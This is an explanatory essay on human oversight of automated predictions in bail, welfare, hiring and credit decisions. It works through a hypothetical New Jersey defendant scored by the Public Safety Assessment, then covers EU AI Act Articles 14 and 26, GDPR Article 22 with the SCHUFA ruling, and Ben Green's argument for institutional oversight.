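# Human oversight of automated decisions that affect a person's liberty or life chances

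## How predictions about people enter decisions, and what human oversight means

Human oversight of automated decisions means having people monitor, interpret, correct or stop an automated system while it is in use. Lawmakers often require it for systems that can affect a person's liberty or life chances.

In many of these decisions, the automated part is a prediction of what a particular person will do or undergo, based on patterns in data about other people. American judges consult such predictions when they decide whether a defendant should wait for trial at home or in jail. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reports that Pennsylvania's parole board has used a machine-learning tool to assess the risk of new crimes. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes child protection workers who use predictive models to choose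 which families to investigate, and welfare agencies that use algorithms to decide who is eligible for benefits. Recruiters use software that recommends candidates. In 2020 the British exam regulator Ofqual used each school's past results to adjust the school-leaving grades on which university places depend.

A prediction differs from an automated rule or calculation because it concerns something that has not happened yet. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, matched tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and often sent a debt notice where the two disagreed. This was a calculation about the past, so someone with the right documents could have found out whether the recipient owed the money. When a court estimates that a defendant will commit a violent offence next spring, nobody can yet check the estimate against the facts. A reviewer can still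 check the inputs, ask how the tool has performed on other people, and look for something about this person that the data leave out.

### One defendant, from record to decision

In a hypothetical case, police in New Jersey arrest a 20-year-old man for an assault that counts as a violent offence. He had no firearm. He has no convictions and has never missed a court date, but an earlier charge against him is still pending.

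The court scores him with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the philanthropic organisation Arnold Ventures created in 2013. Its developers gathered 1.5 million cases from nearly 300 American jurisdictions and could use about half of them, according to the *Guide to Pretrial Advancement Readiness* from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), a US initiative that helps courts adopt the tool. They could not use the others because the defendant had stayed in jail, so nobody could observe his behaviour on release, or because the record had gaps. From the usable cases, the researchers picked nine facts that best predicted what people did on release. These concern age, the current charge, pending charges, earlier convictions and sentences, and missed court dates. Staff look up the facts and software adds the points; APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) rule out calculation by hand. The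 young man's scores, using the point values in APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), are as follows.

| Predicted outcome | His points | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing a court date | Pending charge: 1 | 2 on a scale of 1 to 6 |
| Any new arrest | Aged 22 or younger: 2; pending charge: 3 | 4 on a scale of 1 to 6 |
| New arrest for violence | Violent charge: 2; violent charge at 20 or younger: 1; pending charge: 1 | 4 points out of 7: flag |

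A risk score is the number or grade that a system gives a person. A flag is the label "high risk", given to everyone whose score reaches a chosen cut-off, which is four points for violence. This defendant has no convictions, but he reaches four points because of his age, the present accusation, and another that no court has yet tested.

If the cut-off were five, he would have no flag, though nothing about him would have changed. A higher cut-off produces fewer false positives (flagged people who would not have had the predicted outcome) but more false negatives (unflagged people who do have it). More data cannot show which mistake is worse, so Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of threshold "a normative rather than an empirical matter".

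The number of mistakes also depends on the base rate, which is how common the predicted outcome is in the group being assessed. The New Jersey Judiciary reports that among defendants released in 2021 to 2023, more than 17 percent of those with a violence flag faced a new violent charge before their case ended or the follow-up stopped, compared with about 8 percent of those without one. The flag is therefore informative, since it marks a group with roughly twice the rate. Yet about four in five flagged defendants who were released faced no such charge, which is common when a tool predicts a rare outcome.

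Local policy turns a score into a recommendation, and that policy can matter more than the score. Under New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024), a violence flag together with a current violent charge leads to "No Release Recommended" if the charge is serious enough for detention to be lawful. Without the flag, this man's scores of 2 and 4 would lead to a recommendation of release with one phone call and one meeting a month, unless the charge itself called for a stricter one. The matrix in the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* puts the same scores at the third of five risk levels. The flag raises him to the fourth level, where New Orleans still recommends release, under intensive supervision, while New Jersey would recommend jail for the same man with the same scores.

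APPR's *Responsible Use of the PSA* urges courts to keep detention recommendations out of any matrix, arguing that scores alone should never justify jailing someone before trial. New Jersey's framework does not follow this advice.

The recommendation then reaches a judge, who is free to reject it. In New Jersey, the law requires release unless the prosecutor asks for detention. If the prosecutor does ask, a hearing usually follows within five to seven days, and both sides can argue about the score. A decision that departs from the system's recommendation is an override. For example, in *State of New Jersey vs. C.W.* (2017), the trial court refused to detain a defendant although the recommendation listed detention as the preferred option and strict release conditions as the fallback. The court administration later reworded the top category so that it plainly advised against release.

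Dyevre and Shahvaroughi represent the tool's prediction as a function of recorded facts alone, *f(X)*, and the judge's own prediction as *g(X, U, ε)*. *U* stands for informative facts missing from the data, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, and *ε* stands for noise, such as the judge's fatigue or a defendant's manner that reveals little. An override based on *U* can correct the tool, but one based on *ε* makes the forecast worse, and the two may feel much alike to the judge. A judge may also have reasons that are not forecasts, so a departure from the recommendation does not necessarily mean that the judge disputes the risk.

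### What a mistake costs

The defendant has usually spent a day or two in jail before the first decision. If the judge detains him, he may wait a long time for the outcome of his case. The average pretrial period in New Jersey was 337 days for 2023, according to New Jersey Courts. Even if he is acquitted, he cannot recover the time he spent in jail. The Bureau of Justice Assistance, part of the US Department of Justice, says that detention before trial harms detainees and can make later offending more likely, so a mistaken detention may contribute to the conduct it was meant to prevent. American law accordingly treats such detention as an exception: "liberty is the norm", in the Supreme Court's words, quoted by APPR.

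A judge who releases a dangerous man may expose someone else to an injury as permanent as the harm of needless detention. That mistake can be discovered later, because an attack leaves a police record. But no record shows that a detained man would have harmed nobody, or that a rejected applicant would have done the job well.

A person can also lose liberty or opportunities because of how other people behaved. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* opens with a defendant whom a system rates as likely to miss court "based on the behavior of others like him", although he fully intends to appear. The 20-year-old in New Jersey is in a similar position. He does have a pending charge, but his age counts against him only because of how other young defendants behaved. Ofqual's students could object on the same grounds, because their grades depended on how earlier pupils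 at their schools had done.

### Where people can act

People can intervene at four places, and each gives them a different kind of power.

Before adopting a prediction tool, people decide whether to use a prediction at all, which outcome to predict, where to put the cut-off and what should follow from the prediction. These choices settle a great deal before anyone is arrested. In 2022, for example, New Jersey's legislators required pretrial staff to recommend against release for certain gun offences, whatever the score.

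In each decision, a reviewer such as a bail judge, caseworker or recruiter considers the individual case and may depart from the output.

Monitoring many decisions is a separate job from reviewing one. Each year New Jersey's court researchers compute scores for defendants and compare them with what happened while the defendants were on release. The state's figures of 17 and 8 percent come from this comparison, and no judge could have learned them from one hearing. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of monitoring systemic oversight, because it leads to retraining or redesign. The paper distinguishes it from real-time oversight of single outputs and from compliance oversight, in which officers enforce legal and contractual duties.

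Finally, an appeal can get a decision reversed or reconsidered. The prosecution took that route in the C.W. case, and defendants can use it too. An appeal often comes after the loss has begun, and it requires the person to know there is something to contest. People do not always know that an automated system played a part in the decision.

Wherever a prediction enters a decision, a person can be "in the loop", meaning the process cannot produce a decision without them, or "on the loop", meaning the system produces decisions by default but the person can step in to stop or change them. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares the first to a gate and the second to a switch. The judge in New Jersey is in the loop, since nobody goes to jail pending trial without a court order. If the recommendation instead took effect automatically unless a judge vetoed it within a day, the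 judge would be on the loop, and someone could be detained because the judge was too busy to review the recommendation in time. Someone who reviews results once a year and can have the tool adjusted is also on the loop, but the adjustments come too late for the people already scored.

### Being present and being effective

Neither position guarantees that anyone exercises judgement. An official who has to approve every case and does so without reading it is in the loop but oversees nothing. For this reason Baum and Laux reserve the term "human oversight" for people outside the decision chain who have the preparation and capacity to intervene. Most writers use it more broadly, so that a judge who weighs a score also counts, and the quality of the judge's oversight has to be assessed separately.

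The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions use personal data, draws on earlier research to set out four conditions for effective oversight in its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Overseers need a means of intervening, enough information to evaluate the output, the freedom to use their power, and intentions that fit the role. Some of these conditions were missing in Poland's public employment offices, where an algorithm sorted job-seekers into three groups with different levels of support from 2014 to 2019. Advisers had the formal authority to change the result, but they had heavy caseloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to disagree, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

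Even people with time and authority may rely too much on an automated output, a tendency called automation bias. EDPS describes a test in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were incorrect. EDPS also cites police in Durham, England, who made the final custody decisions themselves but frequently followed a tool's assessment of reoffending risk. The Durham example is weaker evidence than a test in which researchers know which outputs are false, because the officers may have been following sound assessments.

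Counting overrides does not show whether oversight works. A reviewer who never overrides the system may be careful or inattentive, and one who often does may be adding errors. Gaube and colleagues judge effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. This is the right test, but it is hard to apply where mistakes leave no trace. According to the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a system that needs frequent human correction to avoid harm has a faulty design and should not be used until it is fixed.

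People disagree about how to handle the case of the young man with the flag. Some think a person must be able to overrule every such decision, and several laws already require some version of that. Green argues that reviewers cannot reliably do what these laws require, and that control belongs with the institutions that adopt the tool and the public to which they answer. Others accept the prediction as the better guide in most cases and want overrides to be rare. Still others would keep some predictions out of these decisions altogether, however good the supervision. These views differ on how much a pattern in other people's lives can reveal about one person, and on whether judges improve on the predictions they overrule. They also differ on whether caseworkers, recruiters and other reviewers catch errors, who should answer for a wrong decision, and what the affected person can do about it.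 In Europe, there is also a practical dispute about whether a technical standard can specify the right arrangement before anyone knows the court, the caseload or the defendant.

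## The case for a person who can overrule each decision

Most laws on automated decisions start from the idea that a person should be able to overrule the system in any individual case. Supporters of this idea need not believe that people predict better than software, because a judge who predicts less accurately on average than the Public Safety Assessment may still know something about a particular defendant that should change the decision.

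Suppose his earlier charge came from a fight, a witness has since named someone else, and the prosecutor plans to drop the case. The software still counts the charge as pending. Without that charge, he would have three points for violence instead of four and would not be flagged. His lawyer can explain this to the judge in a minute. The tool's developers could not have planned for it, because they cannot assign points to every fact that might turn up in a file, and most such facts are too rare to form a pattern in past data.

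A reviewer also has to decide what such a fact should change. *Better together* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) describes a teacher whose student keeps failing exams. The teacher talks to the student, learns that they have a learning disability or have to care for siblings at home, and offers later deadlines or another form of assessment. A school could predict grades more accurately by recording caring duties in a database, but the teacher would still have to judge whether it is fair to hold this student to the same deadline as everyone else.

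Supporters also see the reviewer as a check on error. When European police use software to search airline passenger records for possible criminals, officers review the results before they investigate anyone further, since the software yields only probabilities. Corrêa and colleagues concede that such officers may trust the output too much, or lack the time or knowledge to challenge it, but they still prefer the extra safeguard, at least from a regulator's point of view. This is a judgement about prudence, and it would be much stronger with figures on how many errors the officers catch and how many they add. Green doubts that reviewers can do this work reliably at all.

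Another reason is that an official who decides can be held responsible. She can give her reasons and face consequences. Nobody can sue a risk score, and the threat of a penalty does not make software more careful. This argument holds only if the official had a real choice. If she signs forty refusals an hour because her manager expects it, her signature makes her the person to blame for decisions she did not really make.

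Dignity is the reason that depends least on accuracy. Someone who may go to jail because his risk score reflects what other young men did has a claim to be heard by a person who could still change their mind, even if most such hearings follow the score. European policy documents have often linked oversight to human autonomy, but Corrêa and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act gives a different purpose, which is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including the right to dignity.

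The reason a legislator relies on matters because the argument from error would fail if reviewers added more mistakes than they removed. The argument from dignity would still hold, but its defenders would have to explain why other people should suffer from the additional mistakes.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains the most detailed version of this view in legislation. Its Article 14 covers high-risk systems, which face the Act's strictest duties short of a ban. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education, public benefits, credit, policing, border control and the courts. The Act bans some crime predictions outright, even with human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current wording.

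Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it "effectively" while it is in use. The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. An override button hidden three menus deep would presumably fail the requirement. But because the requirement covers what the design makes possible, a provider can meet it even if the court or employer that buys the system never uses the button.

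Under paragraph 2, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. A provider therefore cannot substitute a human reviewer for decent data or acceptable accuracy. Oversight must also address foreseeable misuse. For example, the provider of a tool that predicts missed court dates should consider that a judge may use it to decide the length of a sentence.

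Under paragraph 3, the measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build them into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to carry out, or do both. For a bail tool, a built-in measure might be a screen that shows which recorded facts produced each point in the score. A measure for the court to carry out might be a rule that the judge reads the police report before opening the score.

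Paragraph 4 lists five things that people assigned to oversight must be able to do. The right-hand column applies them to the New Jersey case, although the Act does not govern American courts.

| Ability under Article 14(4) | What it could mean for a judge who sees a violence flag |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that about four in five flagged defendants who were released faced no new violent charge; notice if the number of flags suddenly doubles |
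| Remain aware of automation bias | Bear in mind that the label may carry more weight than it deserves |
| Interpret the output correctly | Read the flag as "four points or more", and not as "probably violent" |
| Decide not to use the output, or disregard, override or reverse it | Release him under conditions despite the recommendation |
| Intervene in the system's operation or stop it safely | Have the court suspend the tool if it is drawing on the wrong records |

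These abilities differ considerably in strength. The power to disregard or reverse an output "in any particular situation" is the central demand of this view. For automation bias, the paragraph requires only that overseers can stay aware of it, and a provider might try to meet that requirement with a warning in the manual. All five abilities are required only "as appropriate and proportionate", so how much a given reviewer needs is open to argument.

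Article 14 also does not generally require a person to approve each decision before it takes effect. Baum and Laux take the article to call for a person on the loop, although lawyers often treat human oversight as requiring a person in the chain of decision. On Baum and Laux's reading, a benefits system that rejects applications by default could satisfy the article even if nobody read an applicant's file, provided a capable official stood ready to step in.

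Paragraph 5 does require approval for one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which matches people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Separate verification matters because a colleague who merely countersigns adds little.

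EU or national law may lift the two-person rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the rule disproportionate. The exception can therefore remove the Act's strictest form of review in areas where a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border. When police run recorded footage through a biometric identification system, Article 26 still forbids any decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person and is based solely on the system's output.

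### What the deployer has to do

Article 14 would achieve little if courts, agencies and employers could assign oversight to anyone. Article 26 requires deployers to assign it to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions and, where they control the input data, make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

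Deployers also have duties that go beyond individual decisions. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must monitor the system. If they have reason to think it presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend it and notify the authorities. They must also keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Public authorities may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU database. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before introducing such a system at work, and deployers of Annex III systems that make or assist decisions about people must tell those people that the system is being used.

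The division of labour leaves gaps, because a provider in one country may identify the oversight measures while a welfare office in another carries them out with its own staff and budget. Article 26 expressly leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources. Corrêa and colleagues argue that the Act only partly delivers on its aims, and their reasons include this allocation of duties and the lack of rules on how organisations should arrange oversight and how long it should last. Neither article mentions caseloads, so a well-trained reviewer with ninety seconds per file might satisfy a literal reading of both, unless a court or regulator treats time as part of the "necessary support".

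An organisation cannot avoid these duties by adding a reviewer. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines on classification, a high-risk system stays high-risk even when a person takes part in the decision, because the system's purpose is unchanged. The exceptions are narrow, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). Software that extracts information from CVs or schedules interviews can be exempt from the high-risk rules as a procedural or preparatory aid, but software that ranks candidates cannot. Any listed system that profiles individuals stays high-risk even if an exception would otherwise apply, and most predictions about a person are profiling.

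Courts may find it easier to avoid the AI Act through its definition of AI. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) note that some automated decision-making systems are not AI systems under the Act, because the definition requires a system to infer how to generate its outputs. A European court that adopted a points table like New Jersey's could argue that its software only adds up points. The reply would be that researchers derived the points from data. The defendant would face the same flag whether or not the software counted as AI.

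### When the score is already the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right covers decisions made by simple formulas as well as neural networks, because it does not depend on the definition of AI. Article 22 does not apply if a human reviewer has real influence over the decision, whereas adding a reviewer does not change a system's classification under the AI Act.

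The right has three exceptions. An organisation may decide automatically if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the result. A human then gets involved after the decision, and usually only because somebody asked. Criminal courts and police mostly fall under a separate EU directive, which also restricts solely automated decisions.

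Under this arrangement, one company can compute a score, another company's employee can click "refuse", and both can deny having made an automated decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed this problem in the case usually known as SCHUFA.

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay. A woman identified in court papers as OQ was refused a loan after the agency passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to act, so OQ took the matter to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question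 to the EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that SCHUFA's calculation of a credit score was itself an automated decision, because the lender drew "strongly" on the score. The court read "decision" broadly, so that it can include a probability. It relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score is insufficient. The CJEU reasoned that if the bank's refusal were the only decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score. The bank would generally be unable to explain it either, because it had never seen the calculation.

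The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the affected person never invokes it. Scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful unless an exception applies. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that German law provided one, because the relevant provision regulates the use of scores and not their production.

This result is important to supporters of case-by-case review because it means that a person at the end of the process does not count as human oversight merely by being there. The same reasoning could apply well beyond credit. If a vendor's software ranks 400 applicants and the recruiter opens only the top 20 files, the ranking has in effect decided the other 380 cases.

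According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, the judges took the lender's dependence on the score from the referring court's description. They did not have to define "strongly" or say what would follow if banks departed from the score in a tenth of cases, or a third. A high rate of agreement is also ambiguous, since a careful clerk may follow a good score as often as a lazy clerk does. To tell them apart, a court would have to examine what the clerk read, how long she took, and what happened when she disagreed.

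### Britain, Canada and the United States

The United Kingdom inherited Article 22 but replaced it with looser rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, in force since February 2026. Organisations can now generally make significant automated decisions if they tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. For most decisions, British law therefore provides for human involvement after the decision rather than before it. The stricter approach survives mainly for sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

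Under the same Act, a decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing that involvement must consider how far profiling produced the decision, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. A recruiter who rubber-stamps a ranking should therefore fail the British test too, though failing it now triggers safeguards, whereas EU law starts from a prohibition.

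Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019 and revised in 2025, requires federal departments to match human involvement to the stakes of a decision. Before using a system, a department must complete an impact assessment that places the system on one of four levels. The system may decide without direct human involvement on the lower two levels, where effects are brief or easy to reverse, but a human must make the final decision on the upper two, where effects are lasting or hard to reverse. This comes closer than Article 14 to what supporters of case-by-case review want, because it requires human approval and not just a power to intervene. However, the directive does not bind private employers, provincial agencies or the courts, and departments assess their own systems.

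The United States has no general federal statute on human oversight of automated decisions. In April 2025, White House budget office memorandum M-25-21 gave federal agencies a year to apply minimum practices to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people. These practices include suitable human oversight, training for operators and a way to appeal, but officials can waive them. The memorandum does not cover bail judges or private companies.

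State law covers some of these decisions. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score at sentencing but not to let it determine whether someone goes to prison. From January 2027, businesses must follow rules from California's privacy regulator when they use automated technology for significant decisions in areas such as employment, housing, lending and education. Human involvement exempts a business from these rules only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. That short definition comes closer to a usable test than most of the longer laws do.

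### What applies in Europe now

Articles 14 and 26 do not yet bind anyone who uses a prediction tool for an Annex III purpose. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A week before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into certain products that EU safety law already regulates. Its recitals attribute the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

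The standards are very late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and the standard on human oversight was still a draft. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that Brussels has only bought itself time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and objects that the delay left its requirements unchanged. A defender of Article 14 could welcome the unchanged requirements and still regret the additional sixteen months of delay.

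Tools already in use may stay outside the Act for longer. Before the amendment, the Act exempted systems that were on the market by the start date unless their design later changed significantly. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities had to comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If that deadline still stands and only the start date has moved, a welfare office could buy a risk model in 2027 and use it for more than two years before the oversight duties apply.

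The Commission's guidelines on which systems are high-risk are also unfinished, and they will not be binding. The Commission published drafts on 19 May 2026. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. No final version appears to have come out by early December.

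In the meantime, Article 22 of the GDPR provides most of the protection, and the Commission has proposed to change that as well. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. A draft compromise among the member states then left the change out, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The AI amendments reached provisional agreement in May, but the data protection proposal has moved more slowly, and by June the two had "diverged sharply", according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The 2016 wording and the CJEU's interpretation of it remain the law for now.

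### What makes a review meaningful

Supporters of this view want meaningful review, not automatic approval, and it is fair to judge them by that standard. Together, the laws and the arguments for them suggest that a review is meaningful if the reviewer has authority, competence, time, information and real freedom to depart from the system's output.

Authority means the reviewer can change the result herself. A caseworker who may only add a comment for her manager does not have it. If anyone reviews the decision in that case, it is the manager.

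A competent reviewer knows both the field and the tool. She can say what a flag means, which facts went into it and how often such flags are wrong. Before the 2026 amendments, providers and deployers had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, but now they only have to take measures to support its development. Article 26 still requires the people assigned to oversight to be competent. The risk is that other people who handle the output will lack training. For example, an untrained caseworker may read the scores while the trained overseer sits at headquarters.

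Time is the easiest condition to check, and the European articles leave it out. An official with 60 files in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each if she takes no breaks. That is enough time to confirm that a name matches a record, but probably not to telephone the family, wait for a document and reconsider.

A reviewer needs more information than the system's output. In SCHUFA's case, a bank clerk could not have reviewed the score properly, even with plenty of time, because the bank did not have the factors behind it. The order in which a reviewer learns things may also matter. Baum and Laux distinguish people who form a judgement independently of a system from people who form it through the system, and they note that the value of a human check often depends on this difference. If a judge sees the system's flag before reading the file, they may spend the hearing looking for facts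 that fit it. Reading the file first lets them form their own opinion and compare it with the system's.

A reviewer's freedom to depart from the automated recommendation is the hardest condition to verify, because the rules may grant it while managers take it away, as some did in Poland's employment offices. The pressure can also be subtler. If a reviewer has to write a page of reasons whenever she disagrees and nothing when she agrees, agreeing is easier on a busy day. She may also be named in the newspaper if she releases a flagged defendant who then attacks someone, but not if she detains someone needlessly. To encourage honest reviews, an office could ask for brief reasons whether reviewers agree or disagree, and protect staff whose departures were reasonable when they made them.

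A reviewer needs all five, because time doesn't help someone who lacks the file and authority helps little if the reviewer is afraid to use it. Applying the test seriously is expensive and removes much of the saving that leads agencies to buy these systems. A supporter of case-by-case review should accept that consequence. On this view, a welfare office that cannot afford to have someone properly consider each family its model selects should use the model for fewer decisions.

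## The case for overseeing the institution instead of the single decision

Ben Green of the University of Michigan doubts that even a generous budget would make case-by-case review work. Even if a welfare office gave its reviewers an hour per file, trained them well and forbade managers to interfere, on his account they would still miss many of the system's errors and add some of their own. He wants governments to determine whether a tool belongs in a decision, and whether people can supervise it, before it scores anyone.

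### What 41 policies ask of reviewers

Green collected 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. They include 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about American risk tools in criminal justice and child protection. He sorted them by their main demand.

Twenty of the policies, all laws or bills, restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Most of these also let people ask for human intervention after an automated decision.

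Fourteen documents stress that officials keep their discretion, including all ten on the American risk tools. Arnold Ventures, for example, emphasised that judges need not follow the Public Safety Assessment, and New Jersey's courts wrote that it does not replace judicial discretion.

Seven policies require human involvement to be "meaningful". Under these policies, a reviewer should be able to disagree with the system, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information instead of relying on the output.

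These counts show the range of approaches better than how common each one is. Green found the documents through searches and earlier literature, and he picked the risk tools because they were controversial. Legislators have kept passing such rules since his survey. According to Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, Washington State has passed a law requiring a doctor to check any algorithm's proposal to refuse a healthcare benefit.

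### Why Green thinks the policies fail

Green mainly objects that people cannot reliably do what these policies require. A restriction on solely automated decisions does not cover most court and child protection tools, because an official already makes the final decision. Elsewhere, an agency can try to avoid the restriction by adding someone who clicks "confirm", although the SCHUFA ruling has since made that harder in the EU. A right to human intervention afterwards helps only people who know about it and are able to wait.

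He argues that giving officials discretion does not solve the problem either, because most studies suggest that people often reject good predictions and accept bad ones. He adds that explanations can make reviewers trust wrong outputs more, and that training reduces automation bias but does not remove it.

He also gives a reason to expect these results, drawn from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on the "ironies of automation". An agency buys software because it predicts better than the staff, and then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes. A judge would have to recognise when software that usually predicts better than she does has gone wrong, which is harder than making her own prediction. This argument is weaker when the judge has facts that the software lacks, for example if the lawyer for the young man in New Jersey can tell her that the prosecutor is about to drop the earlier charge.

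Green also finds a contradiction in the policies, and he uses the *Loomis* case as an example. Wisconsin's Supreme Court praised risk scores for improving sentencing, but upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. A score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to show a judge a score that is not allowed to change any.

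Ineffective review can also do harm by making a poor tool look acceptable. Green argues that if legislators trust a tool so little that they want staff to override it regularly, the agency should improve the tool or stop using it. The promise of review instead lets the agency promote the tool's accuracy while playing down its influence. Austria's public employment service, for example, praised its job-seeker algorithm as objective and precise, but called it only a "second opinion" when the public grew concerned. When a decision goes wrong, junior staff tend to take the blame for a system that their superiors chose.

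### Humanwashing

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare this use of human review to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how green their products are. Their term covers language that presents a decision system as favorably as possible and omits its drawbacks. They single out the phrase "human in the loop", which blurs the difference between keeping someone informed and giving them control. A remotely operated robot has a real loop, because sensor readings travel to the operator and her commands travel back to the machine, but there is usually no such return path when a recruiter rejects an applicant. They advise readers to ask what effect the human has on the decisions and whether there is evidence of it.

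Their paper does not measure how common humanwashing is, but Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has examined claims of human involvement in recruitment. It gathered evidence from over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 (Carter, 2026, *Recruitment Rewired*). Most employers thought their software only supported decisions, because hiring managers checked the scores and chose whom to advance. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that, in practice, employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions. In one case study, a manager trained to review every score concentrated on the "green" candidates and only glanced at the "red" ones before rejecting them. An unsuccessful applicant may therefore get no proper review even when a successful one in the same process does.

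These employers apparently believed what they told the regulator, so a claim of human review can be unintentionally misleading. EDPS usefully suggests that if staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the process is automated and supervise it accordingly.

### Proof and public approval before use

Green calls his alternative "institutional oversight", meaning control over whether and how an agency uses a system. For high-stakes decisions, the agency would have to go through two stages before adopting a tool.

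The agency would first write a public justification, which must show that the use does not cross a "red line" into uses that would be unjust however accurate the tool became. It would then consider how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the tool is. A trustworthy tool has passed tests of accuracy and fairness on the specific task, predicts an outcome that the agency can measure properly, and is open to inspection. The higher the stakes, the stricter the tests should be. Green combines the two considerations as follows.

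| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy tool** | People decide; the tool helps only where rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy tool** | The tool decides, mostly or entirely | People decide; the tool helps only where rigorous research shows a benefit |

If people and the tool are to work together, the agency must also show that the combination works. Green proposes quick laboratory experiments with laypeople, which can expose obvious problems, followed by experiments with the professionals who would use the tool. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring its staff, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities. None of the 41 policies required testing people and the algorithm together before use.

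In the second stage, the agency publishes its report and waits for approval from the public or a democratically accountable body. Green suggests a city council vote after an open meeting for city departments, and a process like notice-and-comment for state and federal agencies. In notice-and-comment, an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments and explains how the final version responds to them. This process is a weaker check than a council vote because the agency still makes the decision, though courts often examine whether it took the comments seriously.

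### What a court would have to show

Suppose New Jersey's courts had to justify the Public Safety Assessment in this way. Their application might fail immediately, since some campaigners would ban pretrial risk scores outright. If it didn't, the decision would fall in the right-hand column of the table, because a bail judge has to weigh risk against the liberty of someone who has not been convicted. The courts could then use the score only if research showed a benefit. Green sets no numerical thresholds, so the tests below are one way to apply his proposal.

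| Question | What the court would have to show | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Does the tool work here? | How often its flags are right in New Jersey, for different groups of defendants | The flag adds nothing to what the charge already reveals, or is much less reliable for one group |
| Can outsiders check it? | The points, the data behind them and the reason for the cut-off | The formula is secret, or nobody can justify the cut-off |
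| Do judges decide better with it? | How judges handle realistic files with and without scores | Judges who see scores detain more people but are no better at picking out the dangerous ones |
| Do judges catch its mistakes? | How they handle files with planted errors, such as a pending charge that the prosecutor has dropped | They follow the flag anyway |
| Will the court notice later problems? | A plan to publish outcomes, and overrides by race | Nobody has the job of suspending the tool |

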